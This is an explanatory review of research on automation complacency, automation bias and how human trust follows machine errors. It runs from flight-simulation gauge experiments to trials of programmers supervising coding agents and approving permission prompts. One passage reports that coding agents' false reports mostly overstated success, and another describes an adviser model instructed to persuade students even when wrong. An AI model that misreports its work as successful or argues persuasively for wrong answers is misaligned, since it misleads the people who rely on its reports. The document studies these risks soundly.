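The best-known measurements come from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the main experiment in detail. Twenty-four adults used a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They steered with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and supervised an automatic system that managed four engine gauges.

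A pointer on one of the gauges drifted off centre sixteen times in every ten minutes. Usually the system lit a red warning and corrected the fault. When it failed to detect a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault corrected itself.

For half the participants, the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5% (two missed faults every ten minutes) or 56.25% (seven missed faults). For the other half, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Over two hours, participants caught 33% of the faults the system missed when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference was not significant in the first ten minutes but was significant in every later period.

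Whether the steady system missed two faults or seven made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that steadiness makes people complacent, in that they form an early opinion of the system and stop revising it. The data fit that explanation, but each steady group had only six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability itself.

The detection rates also determine how many faults both the system and the person missed. If the 33% detection rate applied to both steady groups, about 8% of all faults went unnoticed with the steady 87.5% system. Only about 5% went unnoticed with the changeable system, even though it missed more than twice as many faults on average, because the people using it kept looking.

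Near the end, the automation stopped working altogether for 20 minutes. People used to the steady system began to catch more faults, but still fewer than the others.

In a second experiment, participants only watched the gauges, and they caught faults very efficiently however reliable the system was. This means that people could see the faults, and missed them in the main experiment mainly because they were also steering or pumping fuel. The result is less pessimistic than Bainbridge's account, in which attention fails even when a person has nothing else to do. It also makes "complacency" harder to interpret, because the experimenters had told participants in the main experiment to focus on steering and fuel as well as to supervise the automation.

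### Rarer failures

A system that misses two faults in ten minutes would be unacceptable in a real aircraft. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman made the automation fail only once in a half-hour session. Fewer people caught the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, and people were worse at detecting it when they had competing tasks.

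Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also tested whether people would notice a single failure, but over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays. They monitored very poorly at realistic levels of reliability. Their monitoring got worse with experience and when the displays took more mental effort to interpret.

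With more reliable automation, trust rose and monitoring declined. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004) found in two closely matching studies that people who reported more trust in the automation were poorer monitors. This doesn't prove that trust made them look less, because people who had missed failures would also have seen less reason to distrust the system.

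People may monitor a more reliable system less well and still miss no more faults, because the system leaves fewer for them to catch. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems* (2012), used an updated version of the same flight simulation and published enough data to compare these two effects. They gave 52 engineering students an alarm that announced gauge faults with one of four levels of reliability, and gave another 13 no alarm. The last column below assumes that students dealt with every fault the alarm announced.

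| Alarm reliability | Faults the alarm missed, per 10 minutes | Share of those that students caught | Share of all faults that nobody caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 of 16 | 75% | 7.9% |
| 75% | 4 of 16 | 71% | 7.4% |
| 87.5% | 2 of 16 | 58% | 5.3% |
| 93.75% | 1 of 16 | 51% | 3.0% |

Students with the best alarm caught the smallest share of the faults it missed, but they let the fewest faults through overall. The differences in the students' detection rates were not statistically significant, and the 51% is based on only 39 faults that the alarm missed, of which students caught 20. By the last ten minutes, the four groups no longer differed significantly in the total number of faults found.

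Rarity has a similar effect when no automation is involved. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in 100 did. When tools were rare, people stopped searching sooner if they hadn't found one. The share of all pictures with an overlooked tool still fell, from 3.5% to 0.3%, because far fewer pictures contained a tool.

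### Following wrong advice

In the experiments described so far, the automation failed by not alerting people to a problem. Skitka's *Automation* also tested how people respond when the automation gives them wrong instructions. She, Mosier and Burdick later published the experiment as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999).

Eighty students used a flight simulation in which 100 events required a response, such as pressing a button when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The others had only the gauges and a map. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students with the aid knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

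Students who relied on the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it overlooked, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of them. These misses were errors of omission. The students with the aid also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

The aid still improved the students' overall results. On the other 88 events, students with the aid averaged 83 correct responses, compared with 72 for those without it. The aid therefore prevented about 11 ordinary errors and caused about six new ones. Students would be better off without it only if an error caused by the aid did nearly twice as much harm as an ordinary error, which could easily be true in a cockpit or in code that pays out refunds.

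Students underestimated the aid, so too much faith in its accuracy doesn't explain their errors. The aid announced 94% of events, but students put the figure at 81% on average. Students also underestimated the two best alarms tested by Onnasch and colleagues, yet still missed faults. Knowing the true reliability would have given them more reason to relax. In Skitka's group, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the events made more errors.

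An error count doesn't show whether a student failed to look at the gauge or looked and believed the aid anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a 2026 philosophy paper, calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. In the web shop, weak bias would mean accepting the report without opening the refund code. The programmer who noticed the missing amount and still trusted the report showed strong bias.

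### When an aid is worse than none

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, combined 22 studies to find how reliable an aid must be to be useful. The joint performance of the person and the aid improved steadily with the aid's reliability. When the aid was less than about 70% reliable, people did worse with it than they would have done without one.

People could ignore a bad aid, but those with a lot to do tend to keep depending on it, and those who try to compensate for its mistakes have less attention left for their other work. Onnasch and colleagues partly confirmed this with eye tracking. Students whose alarm was 68.75% reliable still found more faults than students without an alarm, but to do so they spent just as much time looking at the gauges, and they lost their early advantage in steering.

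The 70% figure is an average over many studies, mostly of aids that pointed something out and left the rest of the work to the user. A coding agent does the work itself, so even an unreliable one can save hours. The success rate needed to make delegation worthwhile depends heavily on how much harm a missed failure would do, so there is no reason to expect a single figure for all programming tasks.

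The effects of automation depend on how much it does as well as how reliable it is. *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also left people less aware of what was going on and less able to cope when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing actions. Coding agents go further still, since they also carry out the actions they choose.

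In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. When people have several tasks, they take attention away from the one that seems to need it least. Because the automation rarely fails, this usually has no bad consequences, and people learn that they can monitor it even less. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Experienced programmers therefore have no obvious protection against either, although the experts studied were mostly pilots and controllers.

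### Is it careless to stop looking?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that missed faults don't prove complacency. A person with three tasks can't watch the gauges all the time, so she will miss some faults however sensibly she divides her attention. To call her complacent, researchers have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often. Looking more often than she should is also a mistake, because it takes time from her other tasks.

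The 1993 experiment shows how hard it is to set such a standard. An unannounced fault lasted ten seconds, so a glance at a random moment had a one-in-30 chance of finding one in progress if the system missed two faults in ten minutes, and about a one-in-nine chance if it missed seven. To judge whether finding one fault justified 30 glances, participants needed to know how much harm the fault did and how much the glances interfered with steering, but they had no figures for either.

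But the same experiment gives some reason to think that people did look too little. People whose steady system missed seven faults in ten minutes had more to find than people whose changeable system missed four or five on average. Both groups had the same tasks and instructions, so the first group had at least as much reason to look, yet they caught far fewer. The people who caught more did not steer or manage fuel any worse, so the extra attention to the gauges apparently did no measurable harm to their other tasks. The argument is weaker for people whose system missed only two faults, because they had less to gain from looking.

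In a later study, *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. The researchers established in advance which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis, and recorded which ones participants opened. Participants generally checked too few readings. Those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least, though not everyone who checked too few made that mistake.

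This standard is clearer than "looked often enough", but it assumes that full verification is worth the effort. Under the cost formula for the web shop, skipping the check is better once the agent is reliable enough.

Dekker and Hollnagel rejected the concept of complacency in *Human factors and folk models* (2004). An investigator might conclude that a crew missed a warning because the crew was complacent, when the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Complacency is then just another name for the event, not an explanation of it, and no evidence could prove the investigator wrong. The definition in NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents is open to this criticism. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, it describes self-satisfaction that may reduce vigilance, "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". An investigator can hardly observe such an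 assumption except through the failure that followed.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), published on Dekker's website, extends the criticism to the whole field. It argues that human-factors specialists tend to treat variation in how people work as a problem to remove, although few of their solutions would work without that variation.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended related concepts, including trust, in 2008, arguing that researchers can define them through measurements and use them to make predictions that could turn out to be false. Bahner and colleagues' experiment meets that requirement because they measured checking separately from mistakes, so they could have found that people who checked very little made no more mistakes than anyone else.

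Eye tracking can also measure attention separately from missed faults, but different eye-tracking measures can give different results. Onnasch and colleagues found that students with better alarms spent less time looking at the gauges, yet the number of looks did not differ significantly between groups. People can also look straight at a reading that contradicts the aid and fail to take it in, which Parasuraman and Manzey compare to looking without seeing. Similarly, a record of which files a programmer opened would not show whether the programmer took in their contents.

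The term is most useful for describing a measured shortfall in checking, and much less useful for explaining the shortfall or assigning blame. The programmer may have skipped the refund test because she stopped thinking about it, because she judged it not worth the time, or because her manager gave her ten minutes.

### From gauges to code

Most of the automation in the laboratory experiments was between 56% and 94% reliable, which is too low for a modern autopilot and closer to the success rates that OpenAI recorded for its coding agents.

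A programmer who supervises several agents, or writes a design document while one of them works, has to divide her attention between tasks much as the participants did. The experiments suggest that she will shift it away from whichever agent has seemed most dependable.

The web shop's test results are also like the green light, because all the tests pass even though partial refunds don't work. Bainbridge recommended automatic alarms for unlikely faults because people are bad at watching for them. She then asked who would notice if the alarm failed, and programmers face the same question whenever they rely on tests.

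The biggest difference between the flight simulation and code review is the time available to catch a fault. A participant who looked away for ten seconds lost the chance, whereas a bad refund call stays in the file until someone changes it, so the programmer can reread it later or ask a colleague. Code review is therefore closer to the search for tools in cluttered pictures, in which people can look as long as they like but may stop too soon. Permission prompts are more like the flight simulation, because they interrupt other work and call for a quick decision.

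Faults in code are also much harder to recognise than gauge faults. Participants could learn in ten minutes of practice that a pointer belongs in the centre, but a refund call without an amount looks like ordinary code unless the reader knows how the new library behaves. A programmer may therefore miss the mistake even when she gives the code her full attention, whereas people caught nearly every gauge fault when they had nothing else to do. Bailey and Scerbo's finding that people monitor demanding displays less well is consistent with this.

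Programmers, however, can check an agent's work in ways the participants couldn't. Bainbridge thought an operator couldn't verify the decisions of a faster and better computer, but a programmer can test the result without following each decision. She can try a partial refund in a test copy of the shop, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require understanding the code.

The experiments were also short, and most participants were students with nothing at stake. Programmers use agents for months, and the results affect their own work. They could therefore check more carefully than the participants did, or they could gradually get used to not checking. The decline over three sessions in Bailey and Scerbo's study is a reason to worry that they will check less, but three sessions are too few to predict what happens over a year.

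Over a year, the agent's reliability will change too, and the user may not notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which 60 people used an aid whose reliability sometimes fell by 5% or 10% without warning. They had up to 100 trials to notice the change, and were less likely to report a small drop when the aid had started at 90% reliability than at 75%.

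## Laboratory research on how trust follows a machine's errors

When an agent becomes less reliable, its user will probably check its work more only if she also trusts it less. Psychologists have studied how trust changes after a machine succeeds or fails, and when a change in trust affects what people do.

### Faults in a simulated plant

In 1992 Lee and Moray published an experiment in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could either leave the work to automatic controllers or take over by hand. When faults occurred, people's trust in the controllers fell, and it recovered only gradually.

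Trust therefore lags behind a machine's current performance. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can describe the lag. A simple version is:

dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

Here T is the person's current trust, T* is the level it would settle at if the machine kept performing as it does now, and τ sets how slowly trust adjusts. Suppose an update makes the web shop's agent worse, so the programmer's trust would eventually settle at 40 points out of 100 instead of 80. If τ is five jobs, her trust will still be about 55 after five jobs and 45 after ten, and in the meantime she may check too little. If a later update repairs the agent, the same lag could make her check too much. In Lee and Moray's 1994 study, a time-series model of this kind accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much people relied on the automation.

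People also tended to take manual control when their confidence in themselves exceeded their trust in the controllers, and to leave the controllers on otherwise. A programmer who is good at payment code and weak at page layout might therefore write the refund code herself and delegate the layout, even if she thinks the agent is equally good at both.

Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

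People who take over by hand also stop seeing how well the automation works, which Lee and See suggest is one reason trust didn't fully recover when the automation became more reliable. In 1996 Muir and Moray found that the more people trusted automation, the more they used it and the less they monitored it. If they then miss its occasional faults, their trust can keep growing.

### An agent that writes good tests and poor designs

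Suppose a coding agent writes acceptable tests 95% of the time but designs new features acceptably only 40% of the time. Lee and See describe several ways in which a programmer's trust might not match this agent's reliability.

A user's trust may be poorly calibrated, for example if she expects good designs 80% of the time or good tests only half the time.

Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of ability. If an agent's success rate is 55 percentage points higher on tests than on designs, a programmer who expects 70% on tests and 60% on designs has noticed the difference but greatly underestimated it. She will probably check both kinds of work about equally. Her poor resolution also means she would barely raise her expectations if an update doubled the agent's success rate on designs.

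Functional specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the system as a whole. A programmer who expects 68% success on everything is right on average if she delegates equal amounts of testing and design, but she will still check the tests too much and the designs too little. Temporal specificity is whether trust follows short-term changes in ability, including those caused by a change of situation. For example, the agent's tests might get much worse in a project with an unusual database, and her trust in them should be lower while she works on that project.

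In the plant experiments, a fault in one controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently, so people can evidently judge machines separately. It may be harder to judge a coding agent's tests separately from its designs, because both come from the same program and its reports on them may sound equally confident.

### Losing trust and regaining it

Failures usually change trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) cites several earlier experiments with this result. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affected both trust and behaviour (complacency and automation bias) more strongly than its correct recommendations did.

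*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that people's average trust in a robot rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after it delivered materials successfully, dropped to 57.0 after a failure, and returned to 65.6 after the robot apologised. In a second task, trust fell from 74.2 to 54.1 after a failure and recovered only to 61.0.

This asymmetry may be rational. Suppose the programmer thinks her new agent is equally likely to be a good one that succeeds in 95% of jobs or a poor one that succeeds in 60%. If its first job succeeds, the probability that it is the good one rises from 50% to 61%. If the job fails, the probability drops to 11%, and it takes five successes in a row to bring it back above 50%. A failure is stronger evidence because the poor agent is eight times as likely as the good one to fail, while the good one is only about 1.6 times as likely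 as the poor one to succeed.

It is less clear whether early or late failures reduce trust more. Lee and See report that people who start with an unreliable system continue to trust it less after it improves. In Sanchez's *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (2006), participants drove a simulated farm vehicle for an hour with a collision-avoidance aid that made errors throughout, only in the first half, or only in the second. The more recent the errors were, the less participants trusted the aid and the less reliable they thought it was.

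Research on robots is also divided. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* describes a study in which early periods of low reliability reduced overall trust more than late ones, but a preliminary study by the same group had a conflicting result. Some of the disagreement may come from when researchers measured trust. An early failure has more time to lower a person's average trust over a session, while a late failure is fresher in memory when people rate their trust at the end.

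In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) had people use an automated car in a driving simulator. The car failed either early or late in the last of three drives. Drivers' trust fell immediately after the failure but eventually returned to its earlier level. They also monitored the car more when the risk was high.

### Easy mistakes and algorithm aversion

A single mistake can make people give up a tool. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey called this pattern algorithm aversion. People who saw an algorithm make even minor mistakes stopped using it and judged it more harshly than they would have judged a human adviser. One possible reason, according to Lee and See, is that people who expect automation to be perfect may reject it when they discover that it isn't. Other researchers have found algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

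Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how strongly people respond to errors. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The rules made it best to bid what they thought the chance was worth, such as 45 cents if they expected a 90% success rate.

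| Failures among the ten attempts | Value of the chance at that success rate | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The value fell by 20 cents from the best tool to the worst, but people's bids fell by only six cents, so their trust had poor resolution in Lee and See's terms. They undervalued the best tool most, though they may have bid low partly because they disliked risk or doubted the prompts they had to write for the new diagrams.

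Earlier experiments suggested that mistakes on easy tasks are especially damaging to trust. People had less trust in an automated aid for spotting targets when it missed ones they could easily see. This reaction is natural, because a person who fails at something easy will usually fail at something hard too. The inference is much less reliable for a language model, which may miscount the items on a list and then write a good database query.

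Anthis and colleagues expected errors on simple diagrams to lower bids more than errors on complex ones, but the average bids, 23 and 25 cents, did not differ significantly. Errors on simple diagrams clearly lowered bids only among people who had seen five errors and rarely read or watched anything about AI. That result came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating.

### False alarms and misses

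The type of error also matters. Meyer distinguishes compliance, which means acting on a warning system's alarms, from reliance, which here means only trusting its silence. In the web shop, a failed test or a remark such as "I am unsure about partial refunds" is an alarm, and a report that mentions no problems is silence. False alarms should make the programmer less willing to comply with warnings, while misses, in which something is wrong and no warning appears, should make her less willing to rely on silence.

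Sanchez tested this with the farm vehicle. Each participant's aid either mostly gave false alarms or mostly missed obstacles, and participants could press a key to check for obstacles themselves. Younger adults whose aid gave false alarms checked more when an alarm sounded, while those whose aid missed obstacles checked more when it was silent.

Experienced farmers adjusted less well. When the aid's errors were misses, at least 70% of the farmers kept double-checking its alarms throughout the hour. Sanchez suggests that farmers are used to sturdy machines that rarely go wrong unless they are broken, so they may have taken any error as a sign of permanent damage.

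False alarms can also lead people to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Sanchez reviews a drone simulation by Dixon and Wickens in which an aid was 67% reliable and made either only false alarms or only misses. People whose aid gave false alarms detected fewer system failures than people with no aid. Those whose aid missed failures did worse at a separate search task, probably because they spent more time watching the gauges. Sanchez points out that the cry-wolf effect seldom appears when people can verify an alarm, because they spend time checking it instead.

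Most of the false claims that Yang and colleagues studied overstated success, so coding agents have a serious problem with misses. A programmer who kept finding faults in work reported as successful would have reason to stop relying on those reports. However, participants in the farm simulation learned the outcome of each action immediately, while the web shop might not discover a wrong refund until someone does the accounts.

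### When nobody reveals the right answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much such feedback matters. Students answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser running on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. Only some students were told the right answer after each conversation.

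| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded in the fifth, with feedback | Persuaded in the fifth, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

The adviser's record made no difference to students who got no feedback. Those who got feedback followed a bad adviser less, but most still accepted its answer to the final question after seeing it fail four times out of four. They felt unsure about that question, which made them easier to persuade.

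Jones and colleagues therefore ran another experiment in which the final question was one the student had answered correctly and with high confidence. With feedback, 67% gave up the right answer to follow an adviser that had always been right, and 21% did so for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, not a statistically significant difference.

Trust started high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. In a further experiment, the language model persuaded 83% of people and human advisers persuaded 65%, which is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms. However, the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible even when it was wrong, and each student had only five short conversations with it.

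Users can get feedback on a tool's reliability by checking its output. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) studied 22 people who checked claims in articles with both an AI tool and manual methods. Twelve of them gained trust when the results agreed and lost it when the results were inconsistent. A programmer who stops checking loses this feedback. Her trust then depends on the failures she notices without checking, which may be a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

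### Predictable and unpredictable failures

Lee and See conclude that a fault's predictability affects trust as much as its size does. In the plant experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large constant one. Once people understood a constant fault, they could compensate for it and keep using the automation.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a similar result with a combat game. The researchers made an AI player stop attacking in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. People who worked out the rule could lure the enemy elsewhere before switching the AI on. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent AI may be a better partner than a more capable one.

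In the web shop example, two agents each succeeded in 90 shops out of 100, but the programmer can save time if she knows when an agent will fail. If she knows that one of them fails only on partial refunds, she can do those ten jobs by hand and delegate the rest without checking them, which takes an average of 21 minutes per shop. The other agent fails at random, so her best choice is to check all 100 jobs, which takes an average of 57 minutes per job and still misses two faults in total.

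Updates can remove this advantage. Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, argue that a new version of an AI should remain compatible with what users have learned about the old one. Suppose an update cuts the predictable agent's failures from ten shops to five, but all five are shops that the programmer no longer checks. If she keeps her old routine, the average rises from 21 minutes to 51, and five faults get through instead of none.

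In theory, then, a user facing random failures should check every job equally until the agent is reliable enough, and then check none. In practice, behaviour seems to depend on whether people see the failures. In the flight simulation, people monitored the automation much more closely when its reliability varied and they could watch the gauges. But even with feedback, Jones and colleagues' students were almost as easily persuaded by an adviser who had been right only half the time, no better than chance, as by a more accurate one. Without feedback, they didn't become more cautious at all.

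None of these experiments compared predictable and random failures at the same average success rate while recording what people checked. Anthis and colleagues propose such a comparison for AI tools, and expect people to rely less on a tool whose errors have no obvious pattern.

### Stated trust and observed reliance

What people say about a machine often differs from how they use it. In Sanchez's experiment, older adults whose aid made errors only in the first half hour rated it as more reliable than others did, but they did not clearly check its alarms less during the second half, when it made no errors. Anthis and colleagues found that errors on easy tasks lowered what participants said they expected from AI but did not significantly lower what they bid to use it.

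Without feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' study still rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer errors than the others, but they followed all three about equally often. The researchers suggest that the students may have sensed a difference too faint to affect their decisions.

Surveys about trust can therefore mislead in either direction. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of people's experiences with false statements by language models, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant one. But lower trust didn't always mean less use. One participant wrote, "It made me a bit suspicious, but I still don't use ChatGPT any less."

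## Controlled experiments with programmers

Trials with programmers resemble the web shop case more closely than experiments with gauges or quiz questions do. Researchers can change the tool or insert a dangerous request into a session, and record what the programmers do.

### One dangerous request among dozens

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest such trial. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about the prompts.

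Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

With this many testers, chance alone probably moved the overall figure by no more than about two percentage points. The decline during a session resembles the fall in monitoring over a long flight simulation, but it accounts for few of the misses. If everyone had refused at the early rate, about 179 testers would have stopped the command instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it. Many testers may already have had the habit of approving, since users approve 97% of these prompts in ordinary work.

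Some of the decline could also reflect who reached 50 prompts. Testers who approve everything at a glance get through more prompts in an hour than those who read them, so they may have been overrepresented among the late cases. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when the dangerous command would appear. It also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it's hard to know how many of the 143 recognised the danger, because someone who refused every seventh prompt without reading any would have scored about the same.

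Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the trial to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with its automated check, and it expects users to get more work out of an agent that interrupts them less. The testers had no projects of their own to protect. If the web shop's programmer approves a command that deletes the order records, she has to explain the loss to her customers, while a tester loses nothing. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how much people catch in their own projects. The trial does show that displaying a prompt doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it.

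With a detection rate this low, the prompts are hard to justify by the time they save. Suppose the agent asks for approval 50 times during the payment job and each answer takes five seconds, for a total of about four minutes. If a dangerous command would lose the programmer 600 minutes, the prompts save more time than they take only if more than about 5% of sessions include such a command. If the programmer caught half of the dangerous commands, the threshold would be about 1.4%.

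We can't infer from this result how well the same testers would have reviewed code, because code review doesn't require an immediate decision. The web shop's programmer, for example, could click through all 50 prompts and still find the refund fault by returning a spatula in the test shop.

### Finding faults in the code itself

Perry and colleagues (2023) found that people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more confident in it. The assistants they used are now obsolete, so the trial is weak evidence of how many faults today's agents produce. But programmers who are wrongly confident in their code still have less reason to check it for faults.

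*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of reviews written by a language model. The AI reviews changed which parts of the code the experts focused on. The experts found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They didn't save time or feel more confident in their conclusions.

In the web shop, an AI review might list a badly named variable and two missing comments. The programmer would probably look at those lines first, and she might feel she had finished checking before she reached the refund call. In the study, however, the AI reviews apparently neither reduced nor increased the number of serious problems the experts found.

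Reviewers can also check more than they need to. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial from October and November 2024 in which an AI system proposed a fix whenever a reviewer commented on a colleague's code change. The fix was meant for the colleague, but reviewers who could see it spent 5.5% longer looking at the change because they felt responsible for checking the fix too. The increase disappeared when the team collapsed the proposed fixes in the reviewers' view.

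This fits a result from Skitka's flight simulation, where students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility made more errors. Whether a programmer checks an agent's work may depend partly on whether she thinks checking is her job. The trial also illustrates that reviewing even a small amount of extra AI output takes time, whether or not the reviewers find anything wrong.

### How much time checking takes

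In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 programmers through 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each. The programmers worked on large, mature projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed their tasks in advance, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one. When the programmers used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

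Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. All said they had to modify it at least sometimes, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. On 44 tasks with usable screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

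If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, reviewing takes about 11 of those 119 minutes (9%), so it accounts for at most 11 of the 19 extra minutes. The programmers also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers (about 4% of the total) and pursuing attempts that they later abandoned. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to get the AI to solve a problem, then threw the changes away and solved it himself.

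The careful reading was probably justified. METR's study of 18 tasks, described earlier, used two of the same projects. Reviewers examined four of the results that had passed the tests, and in one the main function was still missing or wrong.

The slowdown was surprising partly because earlier trials had found speedups. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot finished 56% faster. Becker and colleagues point out that the task was very basic and that the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. The programmers could also see the tests their server had to pass, so they hardly had to check anything else. In METR's trial, the code had to satisfy other maintainers, who wanted documentation, consistent style and tests for the new code.

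The slowdown was also larger on tasks of a kind the programmers already knew well, and several found AI most useful for unfamiliar work. One estimated it had saved him three hours on a feature he had never used before. This is consistent with the cost formula, in which someone who could do the job quickly by hand has less to gain from delegating it. A contractor who would need six hours to replace the web shop's payment library has more to gain from an agent than the shop's own programmer, who would need two.

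The programmers' mistaken belief about their own speed may be the more lasting result. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI would help. A programmer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Similarly, the students in Jones and colleagues' experiment who never learned the right answers kept following a bad adviser.

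The programmers overestimated how much time AI saved, but most of them reported reading everything it wrote. They may have had a realistic view of its errors even though they overrated its usefulness.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) reported these results in February:

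| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates are only weak evidence of a change from a slowdown to a speedup, though better tools could easily have produced one. Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because so many programmers avoided the tasks and conditions that the comparison needed. Some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand.

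A trial can miss a very large speedup if programmers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a programmer has eight one-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. If she submits only the eight short tasks, the trial finds no speedup. Across all nine, AI would have cut her work from 28 hours to 10. One participant said he avoided submitting this kind of task because he dreaded having to do it without AI.

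METR offered $50 an hour instead of the original $150, which may have made the problem worse. One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR concludes that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster.

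The refusals are themselves evidence of reliance, because people turned down paid work on tasks they had chosen rather than do some of it without AI. This doesn't prove that the tools made them faster, since the programmers in the first trial were also confident of a speedup when they were slower.

METR has since tried a design that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) describes a November pilot in which participants were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

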